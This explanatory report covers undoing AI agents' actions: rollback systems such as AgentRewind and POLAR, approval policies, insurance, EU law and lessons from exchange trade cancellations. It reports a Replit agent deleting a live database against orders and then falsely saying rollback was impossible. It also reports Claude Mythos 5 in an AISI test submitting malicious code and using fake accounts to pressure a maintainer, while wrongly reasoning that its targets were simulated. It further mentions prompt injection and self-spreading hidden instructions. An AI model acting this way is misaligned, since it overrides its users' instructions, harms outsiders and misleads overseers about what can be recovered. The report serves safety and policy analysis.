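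Now suppose the colleague had sold a chair and changed the 2 to a 1. A merge cannot determine the correct number for that line, but a compensating action can restore it. The agent knows that it subtracted nine chairs too many, so it adds nine and gets 10. This is correct because the shop started with 12 chairs and has actually sold two.

Even then, the agent cannot undo what people did because of the wrong number. If the file showed only two chairs and the colleague therefore turned away a customer who wanted six, correcting the file does not bring that customer back.

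Waghmare and Sufi found similar problems in other tools. In one test, the agent created a database table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table restored the database to exactly its state before the agent acted, but also destroyed the other person's row. The deletion would have passed a check that only compared the result with the starting state. In another test, a standard command for undoing the latest change to a code project removed a colleague's newer change from the project's history and left the agent's mistake in place.

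They also tested a tool whose database updates became final before it reported back, so the database's own undo command could not reverse them. They could still restore a saved old value with a command that took effect only if nobody had changed that row since. If somebody had, the newer value stayed.

### What recent systems achieve

Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on 82 software engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. An automatic checker reported the first requirement the agent had failed, and a run ended in failure after five consecutive submissions failed on the same requirement. The model was GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models.

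| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rollback | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| AgentRewind without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| AgentRewind without restoring the context | 65.9% |
| AgentRewind without the note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |

Rewinding the agent's context without also rewinding the files was worse than having no rollback. It left the agent working with file changes that its context no longer recorded.

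In one task, the agent had to catalogue a set of image files and leave six deliberately damaged ones untouched. It ran a program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six with valid images. Without rollback, the agent made new damaged files that failed in the right way, but it failed the task because their contents did not match the originals. An agent that could only restart from the beginning got the originals back but lost its finished repairs each time, and it failed after 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before the mistake, chose the right setting and passed.

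The gains were smaller elsewhere. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of tasks, success rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. Zhuang and colleagues also gave the agent another chance at 50 runs that had already failed. It succeeded in 30% of them with AgentRewind, compared with 8% when it simply carried on. Some failures probably had little to do with damaged files.

AgentRewind relies on the agent to notice that it is stuck. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also has a language model review the run at intervals. If the review finds that the agent should go back, the system looks for the latest checkpoint before the obstacle appeared, to save as much work as possible. It also limits what the agent may remember. If the agent had picked up a key before the rollback, a note that it has the key would now be false, but a note of where the key was would still help.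 Average success rose by up to 6.57 percentage points across three sets of tasks.

Before an agent acts, POLAR checks whether the action can be undone. A person lists in advance which tool reverses which and how much is lost. The system then builds a sequence of steps that should undo the proposed action, scores each step between 0 and 1, and uses the lowest score as the score for the whole action. POLAR blocks any action that scores below 0.8. A booking that the agent can cancel for a small fee might score 0.9. An action with one irreversible part scores 0, even if the agent could easily reverse the rest.

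Kang and colleagues tested this with six models in simulated airline, retail and telecoms customer service. Average scores for completing the task rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and industry. On airline tasks, four of the six models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. On retail tasks, the score of one of the larger models fell from 0.455 to 0.213. One likely reason is that customers often want things that nobody can reverse, so an irreversible action is not necessarily a mistake, and an agent that refuses a legitimate request fails the task.

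Systems like these are rare in research. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, June 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, while only 27, or about 6%, had any rollback mechanism. That count combines three different abilities: correcting an agent's own stored information, compensating for a half-finished job, and reversing an outside effect such as a payment. Ding and colleagues thought the last was rarer still. Their survey covers research, not commercial products, so it does not show how many companies keep backups of what their agents change.

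They also pointed out that popular tests of agents check whether an action was right, but not whether anyone could trace and reverse a wrong one. An action may be impossible to reverse later if the agent did not record the necessary information when it acted.

A bigger gap in the rollback tests is that none of them measures effects on outsiders. AgentRewind restores files in the workspace but cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services. Waghmare and Sufi excluded outside observers from their experiments and had people and agents edit one at a time. Kang and colleagues used simulated customers, so no real person could miss a flight. This is like testing trade cancellations in a market where no buyer ever resells. The results are fairly good evidence that agents finish more work when they can return to an earlier state, but almost no evidence on whether other people suffer less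 harm.

### Two incidents and what people recovered

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the software company Replit when the agent deleted a live database, although he had told it to make no more changes. According to Lemkin's posts at the time, the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent wrote that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and it restored the records.

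This case met most of the conditions for restoring the data. A saved copy existed, Lemkin could restore it without asking anyone, and there is no sign that outsiders had acted on the loss. The main obstacle was the agent's answer, because a user who believed it might have given up on recovering the data.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a harder case a year later. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test in which agents had open access to the internet and the developers' filters against misuse were off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Most of these were runs of Claude Mythos 5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. It happened in nine of that model's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the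 most serious run, the agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

The behaviour began on 25 July 2026, and AISI's security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI then worked with GitHub, where the agent had submitted the code, to remove what the agent had left and notify the users it had dealt with. By then, later agents in the test had found and used accounts and files that an earlier one had left behind.

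Removing the accounts and files came fairly close to restoring the original state. For the people who had received the agent's messages, AISI could only explain what had happened, as the shop's agent did in its correction email.

AISI (2026) reported in October that the incident had caused no real-world harm. This was mainly because people became suspicious in time, and much less because of the clean-up. If the maintainer had accepted the code and others had installed it, deleting it from the project would not have removed it from their machines. AISI thought the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases.

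*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI's researchers later repeated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. An agent that misjudges whether the people its actions affect are real will also misjudge which of those actions it can undo, so a rollback system should not rely on the agent's own judgement of what can be undone.

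## What can be done about AI actions that cannot be undone?

Some actions are irreversible only because nobody has built a way to reverse them. A payment service can add a dispute procedure, and an email service can hold messages longer before sending them. In other cases, such as disclosing a patient's medical history, no procedure could undo the action, so people can only prevent it or repair part of the harm afterwards.

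### A proposal for rollback infrastructure

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) proposed deliberately building such procedures, which they call rollback infrastructure. The term covers both the tools that void or undo an agent's actions and a way for people to request their use.

Undoing agents' actions has three proposed uses. One is to reverse an action, such as a wrong payment, that an agent took because it malfunctioned or was hijacked. Another is to stop harm from spreading between agents. If a message contains hidden instructions that make every agent reading it pass it on, the messaging system's operator could delete the unread copies. The third is to make people more willing to deal with agents. Two users could let their agents trade on the condition that an independent monitor will reverse the deal if one agent tricked the other into ignoring its restrictions.

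Chan and colleagues accept that nobody can undo an injury caused by a robot, but they list leaked information among the things a standard procedure might undo. That seems too hopeful, because deleting a leaked file limits how many more people read it but doesn't make earlier readers forget what it said.

The people who would have to carry out reversals may resist. An online shop would struggle to predict demand if customers' agents cancelled 2% of orders one week and 30% the next. Someone would also have to check each request. If the benefits outweigh these drawbacks, Chan and colleagues suggest, governments could step in, as the United States did when it gave cardholders a legal right to dispute fraudulent charges.

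They also thought rollbacks would be useful even if few people adopted them. That is true when an organisation restores its own files, but a refund depends on the seller.

Chan and colleagues left open how people might abuse rollbacks, and later work has begun to answer that. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that sends a payment request and never receives the reply. If it tries again, it may pay twice, so it should first ask the payment service whether the first request went through. After a rollback, the agent may also word its request slightly differently, and the server may then treat it as new. Attackers can exploit this to make an agent repeat an action, or to revive a permission the agent should no longer have. A research system called ACRFence guards against both by recording irreversible effects and checking the record after each rollback.

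### Who pays for the reversal?

If rollbacks were easy to get, developers might put less work into oversight and users might watch their agents less closely. Whoever carries out the reversals would bear the cost. Chan and colleagues suggested dealing with this moral hazard through insurance. Users would get rollbacks only if they paid a premium, a deductible (a fixed initial amount of each loss) or a co-payment (a share of each loss).

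Suppose a company's purchasing agent places 20 wrong orders a year, and each costs the seller $100 to reverse. A checking step that costs $600 a year would prevent 15 of them, saving $1,500. If the sellers bear the whole loss, the company gains nothing by paying for the check. If the company buys insurance for a flat premium of $2,000, the sellers are compensated, but the company still has no reason to check because its premium stays the same. With a 50% co-payment, the check would save the company $750, which is more than the $600 it costs, but with a 20% co-payment it would save only $300.

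An insurer can also reward the check directly by lowering the premium. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for good security, and that nuclear insurers' premiums differ by up to about 40% depending on safety reports. In the example, a 25% discount would save $500, slightly less than the check costs, while a 40% discount would save $800, which would cover it.

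Scholars disagree about whether insurance makes firms safer in practice. Trout and colleagues, many of whom work for insurers or related firms, cite a survey of German businesses. Cyber losses at the insured firms rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. Insurers' security requirements may explain part of that gap, but careful firms may also be more likely to buy insurance, or to qualify for it. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that many scholars are sceptical, and that insurance can encourage criminals, who know that someone will pay. An attacker might hijack an insured AI agent for the same reason.

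Most insurance for AI agents so far is accidental, because older policies cover the risk without mentioning it or charging for it. Some insurers have started to exclude it. Three developers supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, so one fault could produce claims from thousands of customers at once, and co-payments would not solve that problem.

Other proposals try to tie the price of insurance, or liability, more closely to what the agent does. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) estimates losses from an agent's recorded behaviour and the setting it works in. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that insurance determines who pays but not who is responsible, and that it creates moral hazard unless liability depends on factors such as whether anyone verified the agent's limits. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers compulsory insurance for the most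 advanced AI, and favours a narrow, strict requirement over a broad, permissive one.

### Which of the trading rules would carry over?

Exchanges can use fixed criteria because they can compare the price of any trade with a market price. A few AI agent actions can be checked with similar numbers. For example, a payment service could reverse a charge identical to one made a minute earlier, or an order ten times larger than any the customer had placed before. Restoring a file doesn't require a test of error, because the owner can restore it for any reason as long as nobody else has relied on the change. But someone would have to read a message to judge whether it was a mistake, and such rulings would be as hard to predict as those after the Flash Crash.

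A short deadline for cancelling protects the other side from long uncertainty, and the best length depends on how quickly that side acts. A shop that ships goods the next morning loses little if customers' agents can cancel until the evening, but even half an hour is too long for code that other people download immediately. However, victims may discover the harm late. In the UK AI Security Institute's incident, monitoring raised an alert three days after the agents began to misbehave, so a 30-minute limit would have ruled out any complaint. US law gives cardholders 60 days from the bill to dispute an error, which leaves sellers uncertain in the meantime. A short limit for ordinary mistakes and a longer one for fraud would make sense.

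Finding a neutral decision-maker is harder. The model's developer would be judging its own product, and the user's company its own agent. The operator of the platform where the action happened is usually the best candidate, though it may favour the larger customer. An automatic monitor, like the one in Chan and colleagues' example of the two trading agents, would be fast, but both sides would have to trust whoever built it.

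A payment service, like an exchange, knows who the parties are and can notify them. The publisher of faulty software often has no list of who installed it, so it can only post a public warning. The trading rules on notifying parties would carry over to AI agents only if the agents kept a record of whom each action reached.

The rule against helping a firm whose own system failed would block nearly every rollback if it were applied literally to AI agents, because most agent mistakes are failures of the user's own system. Exchanges refused to help Knight because the people who had bought from it at normal prices would have lost, and that reason suggests a better rule. When an agent deletes its owner's files, restoring them takes nothing from anyone, so the owner's carelessness is no reason to refuse. When an outsider has relied on the action, the agent's owner could get a reversal only by paying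 that person's losses, as the futures exchange CME can require of a trader who makes a mistake.

### Who could play the exchange's part?

Some operators of online services have the records and the agreed authority that an exchange has, but only within their own systems.

| Setting | Who could order a reversal | What they could reverse | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email within one company | The company's administrators | Messages still in employees' mailboxes | Whatever people had read |
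| Email between organisations | Nobody, because each provider controls only its own users' mailboxes | Little, unless the recipient's side agrees | The message |
| Software repositories | The hosting company | Published code and fake accounts | Copies on other people's machines |
| Card payments | The card network and the banks | The charge | Fees, and goods already used |
| Cloud services | The provider, at its customer's request | Deleted files, if it kept copies | Data that had left the service |

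Borders are less of an obstacle to undoing an action when a contract binds the parties on both sides. A card network's rules bind banks in many countries, much as an exchange's rules bind its members. Email has no such contract, so if a British company's AI agent sends a false message to a customer in Brazil, neither country's regulator can easily make both email providers delete it. Even the UK institute needed help from GitHub, an American company, to clean up after its own test.

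A person harmed by an agent abroad may not know whom to ask. Chan and colleagues therefore also proposed linking agents to a legally responsible person or company, whose identity could stay hidden unless somebody needed it, such as for a lawsuit. This would make compensation easier to claim, although the victim might still have to sue in a foreign court.

### Delaying an action before it takes effect

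The furniture shop's agent found its mistake after 10 minutes. If the shop had held the card charge and the email for 15 minutes, it could have cancelled both before the customer knew about either.

A delay helps only if a person or a program checks the action in the meantime. Holding every action for an hour would not have helped the UK institute, because its alert came too late. An unanswered request also doesn't have to count as approval. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* describes a design in which a deferred action that times out can end in a rollback.

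The total delay grows with the number of steps. If an agent sends six messages to arrange a delivery and the company holds each for ten minutes, the job takes an hour longer. For an urgent safety warning, even one minute may be too long. There seems to be little direct evidence on how many agent mistakes people would catch during such a delay.

### Asking a person first

Waghmare and Sufi suggest that the approval an agent needs should depend on how recoverable the action is. The agent could make restorable changes on its own and report them afterwards, and could take compensable actions within a pre-approved budget. It would ask every time before an action that is hard to recover from, and would never take an irreversible one without explicit permission.

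Such a policy might interrupt agents less than it seems. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% of all calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. At that rate, an agent would have to ask about eight of every 1,000 calls. An AI model judged each call separately, so it could have missed harm that built up over several steps. Almost half the calls were for software engineering, and agents in other fields may take irreversible actions more often.

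In their own test, Waghmare and Sufi found a greater burden. They used recordings of 2,158 runs by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to work out when different policies would have asked for approval. In some runs, attackers had planted instructions for the agent to find, and the researchers could identify the harmful action in 29 of the successful attacks.

| Policy | Harmful actions held for approval (of 29) | Requests in 1,209 ordinary runs | Successful ordinary runs with no request (of 770) |
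|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only about severe actions | 9 | 1,087 | 312 |
| Ask about every change | 18 | 1,895 | 118 |
| Ask according to recoverability and what the agent has read | 29 | 1,904 | 119 |

The last policy caught 11 more harmful actions than asking about every change, with only nine more approval requests. It caught all 11 because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak, since an agent that has read private data can put that data in the web address. But the policy would have interrupted about 85% of the ordinary runs that had succeeded. If a person took 30 seconds over each approval request, the 1,904 requests would take nearly 16 hours. No person took part in the test, so the results do not show whether anyone would have refused the harmful actions.

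People may stop reading approval requests that come too often, as Chan and colleagues warned. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were not simply careless. Interrupting works well when the agent edits a file, because the user can undo the edit, but it is too late once the agent has sent an email.

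### Limiting how much an agent can do at once

A limit on rate or volume can contain a mistake without anyone having to judge whether an action is right. Suppose an agent is about to send a wrong price to 5,000 customers, and its email system allows it 20 messages an hour. If someone notices within an hour, at most 20 customers will have received the wrong price. But a correct mailing to the same customers would take more than ten days, so the company would need a way to raise the limit for jobs that a person has checked.

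Knight's losses are the best evidence for limits of this kind. Knight had a $2 million limit but had failed to connect it. At the average pace of the unwanted trading, that limit would have stopped the software in less than a second.

A volume limit can't stop a single disastrous action, such as emailing one patient's records to a stranger. It also fails if a company runs 1,000 agents and limits each agent's actions but not the total. The limit therefore has to apply to the total, and the agents must not be able to change it.

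### Releasing a change in stages

In a canary release, a company releases new code, or a new version of an agent, to a small group of users before everyone else. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, applies this to agents that rewrite their own instructions or tools. Each proposed change has to pass tests on data the agent did not use to develop it, and then a limited release, before it becomes permanent.

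A larger first group is more likely to reveal a rare fault. Suppose a fault harms one customer in 1,000. A first release to 500 customers has a 61% chance of harming nobody (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61), and the company would then release the fault to everyone. With 3,000 customers, the chance of missing the fault falls to about 5%, but the company has to wait longer and expose more people to it.

Someone must also examine the results of each stage before the next one begins. Knight installed its new code on a few servers at a time, but nobody checked them, so installing it in stages did not protect the firm.

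Lonkar supports the method with mathematical guarantees and a computer simulation, but not with a trial on real agents. Staging suits software changes much better than single messages or payments, which have no smaller version to try first.

### Containing and repairing the harm

After an AI agent takes an irreversible action, its owner has to stop it from doing more. That usually means halting the agent and withdrawing its passwords and permissions, along with those of any other agents it started. Trout and colleagues describe hotlines that cyber insurers' customers can call at any hour to reach lawyers and investigators the insurer has already approved. They expect AI insurers to need similar teams, though few exist yet, with engineers who can isolate a faulty agent while it is still running.

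The owner then has to warn the people affected, and a warning can prevent harm even when it cannot undo the action. Someone who learns within an hour that an agent has leaked their password can change it before a thief uses it. The owner should explain what was wrong and what recipients should do. The warning should also come from a person or account that the agent did not control, because recipients have good reason to distrust another message from the same source.

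A correction should reach the people who received the original mistake, which again requires a record of who they were. It may not reach those who heard the false information second-hand. Compensation can address the remaining loss, and it works best when the harm can be measured in money. The furniture shop can reimburse a customer's bank fees, but money is a poor substitute for lost medical privacy.

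Trout and colleagues note that without logs of what an agent received, wrote and did, an insurer has little evidence for assessing a claim beyond the customer's own account. Restoring the agent to an earlier state can destroy those logs, so the owner should copy them first.

### What the law requires after an incident

The European Union's AI Act requires reporting, investigation and corrective action after a serious incident, but it does not expressly require anyone to reverse what an AI system did. Under the Act, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. An outage that the operator can fix may therefore not meet the last criterion.

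Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the EU's AI Act as amended in July 2026. The Act classes some systems as "high-risk", such as those that help decide who gets a job or that control safety in the electricity supply. The provider of such a system, usually the company that developed it, must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or an irreversible disruption of infrastructure. Some providers that built both the system and the general-purpose model beneath it report to the EU's AI Office instead, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also explains.

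The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, its investigation must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. An organisation that uses the system must keep the system's logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Distributors may have to withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, but a recall does not undo the system's past decisions. An authority might read "corrective action" to include repairing those decisions, though this is not explicit in the text.

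Most of this has little practical effect yet. The July amendments, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems until December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. The reporting article has applied since August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the furniture shop's agent would probably not be one even after 2028. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents to the AI Office.

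Older laws come closer to requiring reversal, and they apply whether or not AI was involved. US law requires card issuers to correct billing errors, although it is less clear that this covers a purchase by an AI agent that the cardholder had authorised to buy things. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that their personal data be erased in some circumstances. A company that erases the data must also tell anyone it shared the data with, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, so some copies may remain.

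The United States has relied more on advice. In January 2026, NIST, the federal standards institute, asked for views on how to secure AI agents. Respondents wanted the government to offer guidance, promote standards and help firms share information (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*).

### Are markets too different from open networks?

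A sceptic could reject the comparison with trading because stock exchanges deal in standard products, keep a complete record and admit only members who have signed their rules. On the internet, anyone can send an email or publish code without asking permission, and much of the internet's value comes from that openness. An authority able to reverse agents' actions everywhere would need power over everybody's messages and software, and it could do more damage with that power than the agents' mistakes do.

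The comparison does not depend on an exchange for the whole internet, although this is a good argument against building one. Agents do much of their work inside company systems, cloud accounts and card networks, where an operator keeps records and the users have accepted its terms. Such operators can copy the trading rules fairly closely. Reversal will probably work less well on open networks. Cancelling trades left outsiders with losses even with a settlement delay, agreed rules and a price test, and open networks have none of these.

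Exchanges could block bad trades because a computer can compare a price with a permitted band almost instantly, but no similar number shows that an email is false. Delays, approvals and volume limits don't need such a number, so they are easier to apply to AI agents than price bands are. However, the trading record offers little guidance on how long to hold an agent's message, or how many messages an agent should be able to send in an hour.
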